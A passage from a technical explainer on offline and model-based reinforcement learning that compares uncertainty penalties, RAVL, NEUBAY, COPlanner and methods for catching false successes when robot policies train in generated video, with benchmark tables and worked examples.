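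In another experiment, with a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values on Walker2d medium-expert rose past 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a correct value of that size would require rewards of about 10⁸ at every step. The rewards the policy received in the model were below 10 and very close to the true ones.

| Dataset | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
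| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Rewards below 10 cannot add up to a discounted return above 1,000, whatever states the model predicts. Inflated rewards and wrong next states therefore cannot explain values of 10¹⁰, so the excess must come from the value function.

### Using the lowest of several value estimates

*Reach-aware value learning* (RAVL) removes the penalty on model uncertainty and trains several value functions. In each update, it uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

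target = r + γ min over i of Qᵢ(s′,a′)

Sims and colleagues use ten value functions on every dataset except one, which needed thirty. They also add a term to the training objective that encourages the functions to differ. Repeated updates pull the estimates together at states that rollouts pass through, so taking the lowest estimate changes little there. No update does this at edge-of-reach states, so the estimates stay far apart and the lowest is usually much lower than the average. In the simple environment, the value functions did disagree more at edge-of-reach states.

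EDAC uses the same technique without an environment model, but it discourages different behaviour. It trains only on recorded transitions, so its value functions give different estimates for actions unlike those of the behaviour policy. For the heater, the estimates would differ at 70% power because the old thermostat never used it. RAVL can try 70% power in the model and learn what follows, so its value estimates are cautious only for states where the rollouts end.

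With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, and trains in about 70% less time than MOBILE. Its advantage over EDAC comes entirely from HalfCheetah, where it averages 72.5 and EDAC averages 65.5. On Hopper and Walker2d, where the penalty methods failed most badly with the true dynamics, RAVL's value estimates prevent the collapse, but it scores slightly worse than EDAC, so the environment model does not improve the score there.

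RAVL's average with the true dynamics, 96.0, is a little higher than its average with a learned model on the same nine datasets. That comparison slightly favors RAVL, because the researchers retuned the strength of the term that keeps its value functions different when they switched to the true dynamics. On Walker2d medium-expert, they raised it from 1 to 200. The other methods had no such setting to retune, because changing λ has no effect when u is zero.

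### Did penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties mainly prevent the edge-of-reach problem, although their inventors meant them to prevent exploitation of model errors. States at the edge tend to lie far from the dataset, where the model is more uncertain. A penalty on uncertainty therefore discourages the policy from visiting them, even if the model's predictions are correct.

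The experiment with the true dynamics shows that this second problem can ruin a policy on its own. It does not show that model errors are harmless, because it removed the errors and the penalties at the same time. The results with learned models are more direct evidence about the effect of those errors. Predicted rewards were accurate in the three cases the paper reports, and RAVL came close to MOBILE without a penalty. All of RAVL's value functions learn from the same predicted rewards, so taking the lowest estimate gives little protection against an inflated reward. Its good scores therefore suggest that inflated rewards did little harm in these runs.

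The link between the penalty and the edge-of-reach problem is only moderate. The correlation between MOPO's u and the disagreement between RAVL's value functions was 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. Even at 0.49, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. A penalty that works mainly by accident might still be enough, but with correlations of this size it could also be doing something else.

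*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* provides independent evidence that short rollouts contribute to overestimation. Its method has no penalty and normally continues a rollout for as long as the networks agree well enough. A stricter limit on disagreement shortened the rollouts and lowered the average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. The failed policies had estimated values far above their actual performance. If the model's errors had been the main problem, the stricter limit should have helped, because it kept the rollouts to the model's most reliable predictions.

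Rollout length also explains how this fits with the direct evidence of model exploitation. The value estimate at the end of a rollout of k steps has a weight of γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, that is 95% for five steps, 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. A short rollout leaves little room for model error, and nearly the whole target depends on the value function. As rollouts get longer, the target and any overestimate in it come to depend mostly on predicted rewards and states.

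The clearest cases of model exploitation involve long rollouts, which lasted whole episodes in the *Doom* task and 100 steps for the four-legged ANYmal. The *Doom* task used no value function, so value-function errors can't explain the exploitation there. Sims and colleagues used rollouts of only one or five steps on D4RL, where they describe the models as highly accurate. They acknowledge that other tasks may involve both model exploitation and value-function errors.

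Penalties can still help when rollouts are long enough to make the edge-of-reach problem much smaller. On Hopper medium, adding a penalty to the method in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8, although even the best penalty strength hardly changed the average over all twelve datasets. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) run every rollout to the end of the episode, which can take 1,000 steps. Their model predicts several steps ahead directly, so it feeds its own predictions back less often. They still subtract an uncertainty penalty from the value target. In their tests, the longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak.

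RAVL does not always fully replace the penalty. On tasks with camera images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty with λ = 10 because it worked better than no penalty. RAVL averaged 37.6 on these tasks, against 35.5 for a similar method that used the penalty but only one of the two kinds of caution. This difference is small given how much the scores varied between runs.

The claim that penalties worked by accident is therefore plausible for short rollouts on Hopper and Walker2d, but it does not extend to penalties in general. A more accurate model reduces the need to penalize model errors, but the value function may need its own protection, especially if rollouts stay short.

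### Separating reward errors from value errors

To choose a remedy, it helps to know how much of an overestimate comes from each source. Let Q̂ be the estimated value of a policy, averaged over its starting states. The total overestimate has two parts:

Q̂ − J = (Q̂ − Ĵ) + (Ĵ − J)

The overestimate has two parts. The first is the difference between the value estimate and the return the policy gets in the model, and the second is the difference between the model's return and the real one. Suppose the estimate is 140, and the policy returns 100 in the model and 70 in reality. The value function then accounts for 40 of the excess and the model for 30. A perfect model would remove the 30 but might leave the 40.

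An offline learner can measure the first part by running the policy in the model for long enough, adding up the predicted rewards, and comparing the total with the value function's estimate. This test takes little compute and would have exposed the values of 10¹⁰ immediately. A small difference does not prove that the policy is safe, because the value function may have learned the model's errors perfectly. Measuring the second part requires real data on the policy's behaviour.

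The results differ again when the agent keeps collecting real data during training. *Stealing That Free Lunch* gave MBPO a perfect model on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and kept its single-step rollouts. The policy improved on tasks where it had learned nothing with a learned model, but on four of the six it still learned no faster than SAC, which trains only on real data. This failure is milder than the offline collapse, perhaps because an online learner can visit the states it overvalues and start new rollouts from them.

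With the learned model, the values on many of these tasks were far too *low*, sometimes around −10⁸. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* traced this to the reward predictor on one such task, in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up. MBPO trains each network to predict the change in state and the reward together. Because the two have very different scales, errors in the state dominated training, and the networks never learned the reward properly. They predicted rewards near zero, although the real rewards were clearly positive. The model generated most of the data used to train the value function, which therefore learned low values for whatever the policy did.

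Putting every output on the same scale brought the reward error close to zero, and the policy began to improve. It still did worse than SAC until the researchers also made the networks predict the next state instead of the change in state. With both modifications, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed.

A reward penalty could not have fixed this problem, because it would have lowered rewards that were already too low. The researchers also tested two methods related to MBPO that use uncertainty to filter, penalise or reject imagined transitions. Both failed in the same way until the researchers made the same fixes to the model.

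## When does caution keep a policy from finding something better?

A penalty on uncertainty lowers the predicted reward of every poorly known action, including the good ones. Suppose the heater's model predicts that a burst of full power before dawn would warm the room cheaply. This may be the kind of error that training selects, or it may be correct, in which case full power is the improvement the owner wanted. The networks can disagree by the same amount in both cases, and the penalty is then the same. In the earlier calculation with one good action among the unfamiliar ones, a λ of 3 almost eliminated bad choices but left the good action only an 8% chance of outscoring the familiar one.

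How much this caution limits improvement depends on the data. If an expert controlled the heater, there is little left to discover, but if the old thermostat was poor, most of the possible gain lies in settings it never used. It also depends on whether the learner can try those settings during training. An online learner can run the heater at full power and observe the result, while an offline learner can't test that setting until someone installs the finished policy.

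### An arm that nobody has tried

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates the offline case with a two-armed bandit, in which the agent picks one of two options, called arms, at each step and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The first arm gives a reward of 1 half the time. The dataset contains 1,000 choices of the first arm and none of the second. The members of an ensemble trained on these data all predicted about 0.5 for the first arm, but their predictions for the second ranged from below 0.5 to above it. Their disagreement was about ten times as large for the second arm.

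Suppose u is 0.03 for the first arm and 0.3 for the second. With λ = 2, the first arm scores 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. Even if the second yields a reward of 1 every time, it scores only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the policy always chooses the first. Experience cannot change this choice, because u depends only on the action. In an imagined episode where the second arm has just yielded a reward ten times in a row, the learner still deducts 0.6 for choosing it again.

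The researchers compared penalised agents with one trained without a penalty. In each imagined episode of 100 choices, a single network from the ensemble supplied all the rewards, so the second arm gave high rewards in some episodes and low rewards in others. The unpenalised agent could remember its earlier choices and rewards, and it learned to try the second arm briefly and then commit to the arm that seemed better.

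The agents then played real bandits in which the second arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. When the second arm was worse than the first, the unpenalised agent earned slightly less than the heavily penalised one because it lost some reward by trying the second arm. When the second arm was better, the unpenalised agent earned more, while the heavily penalised one never left the first arm.

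A simple rule shows the size of this trade-off. The rule is to try the second arm ten times, keep it if it gives a reward at least six times, and otherwise return to the first arm. The table gives the expected total reward over 100 choices.

| Chance that the second arm pays | Always the first arm | Ten trials, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 |
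| 0.70 | 50 | 67.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 |

The rule can gain almost 50 and lose at most 5, since it makes only ten trials and each loses at most 0.5.

### The average case and the worst case

The two kinds of agent have different objectives. Robust methods such as RAMBO maximise the return in the worst environment that fits the data, and a reward penalty is a softer version of the same idea. The *Bayesian* objective replaces the worst case with an average:

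max over π of E[V(π, m)], with m drawn from P(m | D)

Here V(π, m) is the return of policy π in environment m, and P(m | D) is the *posterior*, the probability the learner assigns to each possible environment m after seeing the dataset D. In practice, the learner treats the networks of an ensemble as equally likely samples from the posterior.

Suppose every payout probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the second arm. The ten-trial rule then earns 60.2 on average and 45 in the worst case, where the second arm never pays. Staying with the first arm earns 50 in both cases. The ten-trial rule is therefore better under the Bayesian objective but worse under the worst-case objective.

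The policy needs memory to benefit. A policy that always chose the second arm would also average 50, because that arm gives a reward half the time on average. The extra 10.2 comes entirely from reacting to the results of the trials.

Averaging over many models also weakens the selection of inflated predictions, as MBPO's random choice of network does. With 100 networks that have independent errors, the overestimate of 0.77 in the ten-action example would fall to about 0.08. But the Bayesian objective loses the penalty's theoretical guarantee, because an average over environments is not a lower bound on the real return. The ten-trial rule has an expected return of 60.2 under the posterior, but its real return is 45 if the second arm never gives a reward.

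The paper also proves that the Bayesian policy can beat the worst-case policy by a definite margin. The proof measures how well the data cover a policy's behaviour by dividing a model's squared error along the policy's path by its squared error on the data. Suppose one model has squared errors of 0.02 on the path and 0.01 on the data, a ratio of 2. A second model fits the data perfectly but has a squared error of 0.5 on the path, so its ratio is infinite. The worst-case analysis uses this second ratio. The Bayesian analysis averages each error over the posterior before dividing, which gives about 2.5 if the second model has a posterior probability of 1%.

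This theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It assumes that the real environment is among those possible under the posterior, and that the data cover the behaviour of both the best policy and the Bayesian policy reasonably well.

### Long rollouts instead of a penalty

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", is the paper's method for applying this objective to robots and other larger problems. It works as follows.

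1. Train 128 networks on the dataset and keep the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions.
2. Pick a recorded *history*, meaning everything the agent observed and did in an episode up to some step. Pick one network and let the policy continue the episode inside it.
3. Stop when the episode ends, or when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the largest value found anywhere in the recorded data.
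4. Update the policy and the value function on both the recorded and the imagined parts. Both are recurrent networks, which can carry information from the start of an episode to its end.

NEUBAY keeps the same network for the whole rollout, whereas MBPO picks a new one at every step. A real environment keeps the same rules throughout an episode, so what the policy learns early in a rollout has to stay true later. In principle, keeping the same network also lets the policy recognise it and learn to exploit its mistakes. This does no harm in the bandit, where each network represents a possible payout, but it could if none of the networks resembles reality.

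Without a penalty, the main danger is an inflated value estimate at the end of the rollout, as in the edge-of-reach problem. NEUBAY reduces it by making rollouts long. Let Q be the learned value at the start of a rollout of H steps and Q* the policy's correct value in the model. Then

|Q − Q*| ≤ Σ γʲδⱼ + γᴴε

The sum runs over the H steps, ε is the error of the value estimate at the last state, and the δ terms are the small errors left over from each update. If γ = 0.99 and the last estimate is 200 too high, it contributes at most 190 to the error at the start of a five-step rollout, but at most 1.3 if the rollout lasts 500 steps. Leftover errors of 0.05 per update add at most 5, however long the rollout is. The bound compares values within the model, so it excludes the additional error from the model itself.

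When a rollout ends early, NEUBAY uses the value estimate in place of the missing steps, whereas MOReL penalizes the policy. A policy trained with NEUBAY can therefore still move toward uncertain regions if the estimated return there is high.

Long rollouts also require a model whose errors do not explode. NEUBAY uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside each network to a fixed overall size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting state can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. Across 18 combinations of training and test data, the largest errors exploded in 16 without normalisation and in none with it.

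On 21 of the 23 tasks whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollout on each task lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps. In a test of whether this length mattered, the average score on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets was 14.8 with rollouts fixed at 3 steps, 24.8 at 10 and 70.6 at 256, compared with 80.1 when an uncertainty threshold based on disagreement set the length. Most of the benefit therefore came from long rollouts, and the threshold added a smaller gain.

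NEUBAY still has some safeguards against overestimation. Its threshold keeps rollouts within the range of uncertainty found in the data. Its value targets use the lower of two estimates drawn from ten value functions. On 11 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the best setting gave recorded data at least half the weight in training, while MOPO's batches were 5% recorded data. The results below therefore test removing the explicit penalty while keeping these milder safeguards.

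### Where cautious methods still win

The researchers tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its average score on each benchmark with that of the best cautious model-based method, which was VIPO for both sets of locomotion tasks, MoMo for the robot hand and LEQ for the mazes.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
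| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had a lower average on every benchmark. It set a new best score on seven individual datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. The largest was on a robot-hand dataset for handling a pen, where it scored 91.3 and the best earlier model-based method scored 74.1. (ReBRAC, a cautious method that uses no environment model, scored 102.8 on the same data.)

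NEUBAY's performance depends more on the type of data than on the benchmark. The researchers sorted the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how much of the environment it covered. They then counted how often NEUBAY was among the best methods, meaning that its average was not significantly below the highest.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
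| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This pattern partly fits the bandit. A policy gains little by staying close to poor recorded behaviour. If the data are decent but narrow, cautious methods can stay with behaviour that works, while the model has little information about anything else. The counts somewhat favour NEUBAY, because a method whose scores vary widely between training runs is harder to distinguish from the best. On Walker2d medium-replay, for example, it scored 99.3 with a standard deviation of 19.3.

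Adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers scaled u to average 1 on the recorded data and tried four penalty strengths. For the robot hand and the mazes, the averages cover only the datasets where the method scored above zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
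| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties lowered scores most on the datasets with the worst recorded behaviour. A penalty of λ = 5 reduced the score from 34.1 to 0 on Walker2d random and from 37.0 to 1.2 on HalfCheetah random. On the medium-expert datasets, which contain good behaviour to fall back on, the same penalty lowered scores by 5 to 13 points. But there were exceptions, such as Hopper random, where the smallest penalty nearly doubled the score from 24.5 to 48.2. The comparison favours λ = 0 because the researchers chose the other settings for the version without a penalty and kept them when they added one.

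In the mazes, even a very small penalty made the policy fail. The robot gets no useful signal until it reaches the goal, and NEUBAY's failed policies often stayed near the start or ran into walls. A penalty further discourages such a policy from leaving familiar areas. But removing the penalty did not solve the problem. NEUBAY scored almost nothing on both datasets for the largest maze, while LEQ, which deliberately learns low value estimates, reached the goal there in about 60% of episodes. Caution about values and caution about the model's rewards can therefore affect exploration quite differently.

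Memory mattered less in the locomotion tasks than one would expect from the bandit. Without it, the average score on D4RL locomotion fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on NeoRL it rose from 64.7 to 66.8. The researchers suggest that a single observation in these tasks often reveals enough about the environment. In the mazes, where the robot has to work out the layout as it goes, removing memory reduced the average from 43.2 to 1.3. Most of the locomotion results are therefore evidence for long rollouts without a penalty, and only weak evidence that trying things during deployment helps.

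These scores also depend on tuning in the real environment. For each dataset, the researchers chose the weight of the recorded data and the learning rate of the memory networks by the return of the finished policy. The comparison is reasonably fair because the other methods were given the same kind of tuning. But someone with only a dataset could not do this tuning, and would still have to choose settings offline even with λ removed.

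### Rewarding uncertainty during real trials

An online learner can treat uncertainty about an action as a reason to try it. The classic example of this *optimism under uncertainty* is R-Max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002 for environments with few enough states and actions to count. Until the agent has tried an action in a given state m times, its model assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward at every step. After m trials, the model uses the recorded outcomes instead. The agent always follows the policy that is best in this model.

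R-Max assumes that unknown actions earn the highest possible reward, whereas MOReL sends every unknown action to a state with a low reward. If the R-Max agent's plan includes an unknown action, the agent soon gets data about it, and this can happen only a limited number of times before everything within reach is known. If the plan avoids unknown actions, the known behaviour must be worth more than the unknown actions would be even under R-Max's optimistic assumption, so the agent is already close to the best possible return.

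Optimism works online because real trials correct overestimates. If R-Max overestimates the reward for full power, the estimate is corrected after m attempts. A cautious agent that underestimates this reward may never correct its mistake, because it never tries that setting. Optimism is risky offline because there are no new trials to correct an overestimate. When Zhai and colleagues (2024) made MOPO optimistic instead of pessimistic, it did well on HalfCheetah random but worse on other D4RL tasks.

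Counting state visits is impossible when states are continuous, so later methods use the ensemble's disagreement instead. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this disagreement as a penalty in imagined rollouts and as a bonus in the real environment.

1. Let the policy propose several candidate actions, usually five.
2. For each candidate, run the model a few steps ahead, with the policy choosing the later actions.
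3. Add up the predicted rewards and the uncertainty along each path: score = Σ (r + αu).
4. Take the first action of the path with the highest score.

The uncertainty u is the variance of the networks' predictions. With MBPO as the base algorithm, α is 1 in the real environment and −2 in imagined rollouts. Suppose the heater's full-power path has a predicted reward of −6 and a total uncertainty of 2, while a 60% path has a predicted reward of −5 and a total uncertainty of 0.1. Each path's score is its predicted reward plus α times its total uncertainty. In the real house, the scores are −4 for full power and −4.9 for 60%, so the agent tries full power. In an imagined rollout, they are −10 and −5.2, so the agent picks 60%.

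The bonus does not send the agent to every unknown state, because predicted reward also counts. Wang and colleagues argue that a model does not need to learn about regions with low rewards. A walking robot can fall over in many ways, and learning to predict them all would not help it walk.

Unlike MOPO, COPlanner trains the policy on the unmodified reward. The uncertainty affects only which imagined transitions the policy learns from. The policy's goal therefore stays the same, but any inflated reward that enters the training data is not reduced.

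Wang and colleagues added this procedure to MBPO and to DreamerV3, an agent that learns from camera images and trains its policy inside a compressed model. They averaged every result over eight training runs.

| Base algorithm and tasks | Gain in final performance | Saving in real data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO, 8 DeepMind Control tasks | 16.9% | efficiency up 40% on average |
| MBPO, 4 MuJoCo tasks | 32.8% | efficiency nearly doubled |
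| DreamerV3, 8 tasks with images | 9.6% | efficiency more than doubled |

On one walking task, MBPO needed 100,000 real steps to reach a score of 700, while the combined method needed about 60,000. The combined method requires extra computation, since predicting five steps for each of five candidates takes 25 predictions for every action chosen.

Wang and colleagues also tested the bonus and the penalty separately on four tasks. The bonus alone greatly improved results on all four. The penalty alone helped less, and it could do harm on the tasks with images. In one training run with only the penalty, on a task where the agent has to swing up a pole for rare rewards, the agent never learned a useful policy. On a task where a one-legged body has to hop, learning was slower at first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to imagined rollouts that avoided regions with both high uncertainty and high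 reward. Using both the bonus and the penalty gave the best results, so caution in the model was useful as long as the agent kept exploring outside it.

The model's prediction error changed in a similar way. On the two image tasks that Wang and colleagues examined, exploration first raised the error above plain DreamerV3's because the agent was collecting more varied data. Later in training, the error fell well below DreamerV3's.

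### Reasons to keep the penalty

COPlanner ran its trials in simulators, where a robot that falls can start again. In the bandit, too, a bad trial loses at most 0.5, and the first arm is still available afterwards. Real trials can do permanent damage. Suppose that in one in ten of the environments that fit the data, the first attempt at the second arm breaks the whole machine, which then pays nothing. In the others, every payout is equally likely, as before. The ten-trial rule now averages 0.9 × 60.2 = 54.2, still more than the 50 from always choosing the first arm. Maximising the average therefore means taking a 10% chance of losing everything for an average gain of 4.2.

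A designer could include the damage in the reward. If breaking the machine also subtracted 50 from the reward, the average would fall to 49.2 and the policy would stay with the first arm. This works only if enough of the models predict the damage. Guarantees for optimistic exploration have a similar limit, because they generally assume that the agent can recover from a bad trial.

The posterior may also be wrong. In the bandit, the data contained nothing about the second arm, so the spread of the ensemble's predictions for it came from how the networks happened to extrapolate. That spread was wide enough to include the truth. With the heater's hidden safety switch, however, all 100 networks might predict a warm room. The policy would then never have practised in an environment where full power fails, so it might not know how to respond to a cold room. A reward penalty based on disagreement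 would miss this error too, but COMBO would not, because it does not rely on disagreement. The NEUBAY paper suggests that poor posteriors may explain the method's weak results on narrow data.

Finally, adaptation takes time during deployment. The ten trials give up about the same reward however long the episode lasts, but their benefit grows with the number of choices that remain. If the second arm gives a reward with a probability of 0.7, the ten-trial rule gains 17.3 over 100 choices and only 3.7 over 20. If the probability is 0.3, it loses 2.9 over 100 choices and 2.1 over 20. NEUBAY's memory covers only one episode, so the policy has to repeat its trials in the next one unless someone carries the history over. In medicine, if each patient is a new episode, the policy would repeat its trials on every patient.

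*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* recommends its method for data of low quality or moderate coverage, when the policy can adapt after deployment. It suggests restoring the uncertainty penalty for safety-critical uses.

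## How is the problem handled in video and language world models?

Most of the environment models described so far predict a short list of numbers, such as a room temperature or the angles of a robot's joints. The models now used to train general-purpose robots and software agents generate what the policy would see next, such as video or the text of a web page. Training still favours behaviour that the model overrates, but several of the earlier remedies do not suit these models.

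A convincing video may still be a wrong prediction. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between coherence from frame to frame and consistency with an underlying world. For example, a generated video can show a gripper lifting a cup smoothly when the real cup would have slipped. Text world models have the same problem. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes predicted pages that closely match the real page but leave out the one product the agent was looking for.

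The environment model generates a video, and the reward often comes from a second model, the judge, which classifies whether the video shows the robot completing the task. An inflated reward can therefore come from an error in either the video or the judgement. A *false success* is an attempt that the judge scores as successful but that fails when the same actions are really executed. It earns the full reward because the judge usually outputs only success or failure.

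Ensembles are also much harder to train and run here, since one of the video models in this section has about 5 billion parameters. For some software environments, a language model can avoid the problem entirely by writing a program that simulates the environment. Li and colleagues note that such programs give repeatable, checkable results but work only when the environment's rules can be written down, which is not the case for everyday web browsing.

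### Scoring attempts against each other

Most of the methods below train the policy with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The policy attempts the same task several times, often eight, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

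Suppose the model reports two successes and six failures, but one of the successes is false. The table shows the advantages before and after correcting that label.

| Attempt | With the false success | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 1.62 | 2.47 |
| False success | 1.62 | −0.35 |
| Each of the six failures | −0.54 | −0.35 |

The single wrong label changes all eight advantages because it affects both the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model instead reports eight false successes, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. Correcting the labels changes every reward to 0 but leaves the advantages at zero, so the eight errors harm the update less than the single error does.

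GRPO does not use a value function, so it cannot produce the inflated value estimates that cause the edge-of-reach problem. Any overestimate must come from the generated video or text, or from the judge.

### Training robots in generated video

The policies here are *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They first learn by imitation and then practise inside a video model. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies the arrangement, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the goal, and Long contains long tasks. As with MuJoCo, the tests treat the simulator as the real environment.

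*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies exploit video world models. It uses *hallucination* to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. In its training curves, the success rate inside the video model could keep rising while the real success rate lagged behind. One cause is that the policy drifts away from the data the video model was trained on.

WoVR's main remedy is to update the video model partway through.

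1. Collect 1,500 trajectories with the original policy and train the video model on them.
2. Train the policy inside the video model.
3. Collect another 1,000 trajectories with the improved policy.
4. Refine the video model on the new data and continue training the policy in it.

This is the MBPO loop with a single return to the real environment instead of one every 1,000 steps. After the refinement, the imagined and real success rates were closer. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came only from more data. The success rates below are averages over the Spatial and Object suites, where the original policy succeeded 50.0% of the time.

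| Data for the video model | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| 1,500 trajectories from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 trajectories from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand more trajectories from the original policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand from the improved policy added 6.7. The improved policy's trajectories record what really happens when the robot does what it learned to do in the model.

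WoVR also starts some rollouts near the point where the original policy tends to fail, such as just before a grasp. The video model then predicts fewer frames before the part that decides the outcome. MBPO similarly starts its short rollouts from recorded states. Without this change to WoVR, the average fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

Across all four suites, WoVR raised the success rate of a policy trained on one demonstration per task from 40.5% to 69.5%. On real robots, with three tasks each and 30 trials per task, the success rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm. But the refinement requires running the half-trained policy on the real robot, which a strictly offline learner cannot do.

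*Dual-Noise Verification* is a check for false successes that requires no new real data. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* for an especially risky setting, in which the video model has never seen the tasks the policy is learning. The video model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into video frames, so different noise can produce a different video for the same actions.

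1. Let the policy attempt a task eight times in the video model.
2. Ask a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, whether each video shows a success.
3. For every apparent success, generate a second video from the same actions with fresh noise.
4. If the judge sees a failure in the second video, set that attempt's advantage to zero. If this happens to more than two attempts in a group, discard the whole group.

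Wang and colleagues present this penalty as a version of the uncertainty penalties in MOPO and MOReL that is practical to compute for a large video model. It compares the judge's verdicts on two videos rather than the videos themselves, so a difference in the background matters only if it changes the verdict.

If the model shows success in a fraction p of the videos it could generate for a sequence of actions, an apparent success passes the second test with probability p. The check therefore removes 70% of the false successes that appear in 30% of videos, but none of those that appear in every video. An ensemble similarly misses errors that its networks share. The check can also remove real successes, because a grasp that works half the time fails the second test half the time.

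The success rates below are averages over the four suites. Before any practice in the video model, the policy succeeded 43.4% of the time.

| Video model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the target tasks | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| Also saw ten demonstrations per suite | 54.5% | 57.1% |

Each average comes from 2,000 test episodes, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone. Neither gain would be convincing by itself, but the check helped in all eight pairings of a suite and a model. The gains were largest, at 5.0 and 5.8 points, on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. With the second videos, video generation took about 1.3 times as long.

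The check depends on the quality of both the model and the judge. On the Object suite, the model that had not been trained on the target tasks produced such poor videos that training hardly helped, with or without the check. On the Goal suite, the judge was the weak part. When Wang and colleagues tested it on videos of real attempts at those tasks, only 61% of the attempts it labelled successful actually were, and it identified only about a quarter of the real successes.

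Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the doubtful attempts and reduce their rewards. A separate network watches each stretch of eight generated frames and gives it a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The reward R then becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

where α sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does in the original reward penalty. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a reward of 1 falls to 0.85.

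To train the scoring network, Chen and colleagues generated videos from recorded actions and compared them with the real camera footage. The target score combines measures of image-feature similarity, scene depth, motion and image quality. Imagined rollouts have no real frames for comparison, so the network estimates the score from the generated frames, the actions and two earlier images.

On 50 video clips that people had labelled, 18 of them as hallucinated, a hallucinated clip had a higher score than a faithful one 94% of the time. With a score based on image quality alone, the figure was 31%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The hallucinated clips tended to look better than the faithful ones, so image quality does not protect against exploitation.

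Multiplying the reward avoids one danger of subtracting a penalty from it. In the audit of the walking robot, a policy learned to fall over at once because the penalty for each further step exceeded the reward. With multiplication, the reward never drops below zero as long as α is at most 1, so the policy gains nothing by ending an episode early.

However, GRPO can cancel the penalty. If every success in a group has H = 0.5, all their rewards fall to 0.85, but the standard deviation falls by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. The penalty works only through differences within a group, and GRPO can magnify these. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, four with a reward of 0.85 and four with 0.88. Their advantages are −0.94 and +0.94, the same as if four attempts had failed and four had succeeded. A small error in the hallucination score could then determine the whole update.

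In the tests, the penalty helped on two suites out of three.

| Suite | Without the score | With the score, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 60.9% | 63.7% |

On Goal, α = 1 gave 66.2%, so the best α depends on the task, as the best λ does. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how α was chosen, describing both a separate choice for each suite and a fixed value of 0.3. The published Goal score is the one for 0.3. The comparison between values of α used success rates measured outside the video model.

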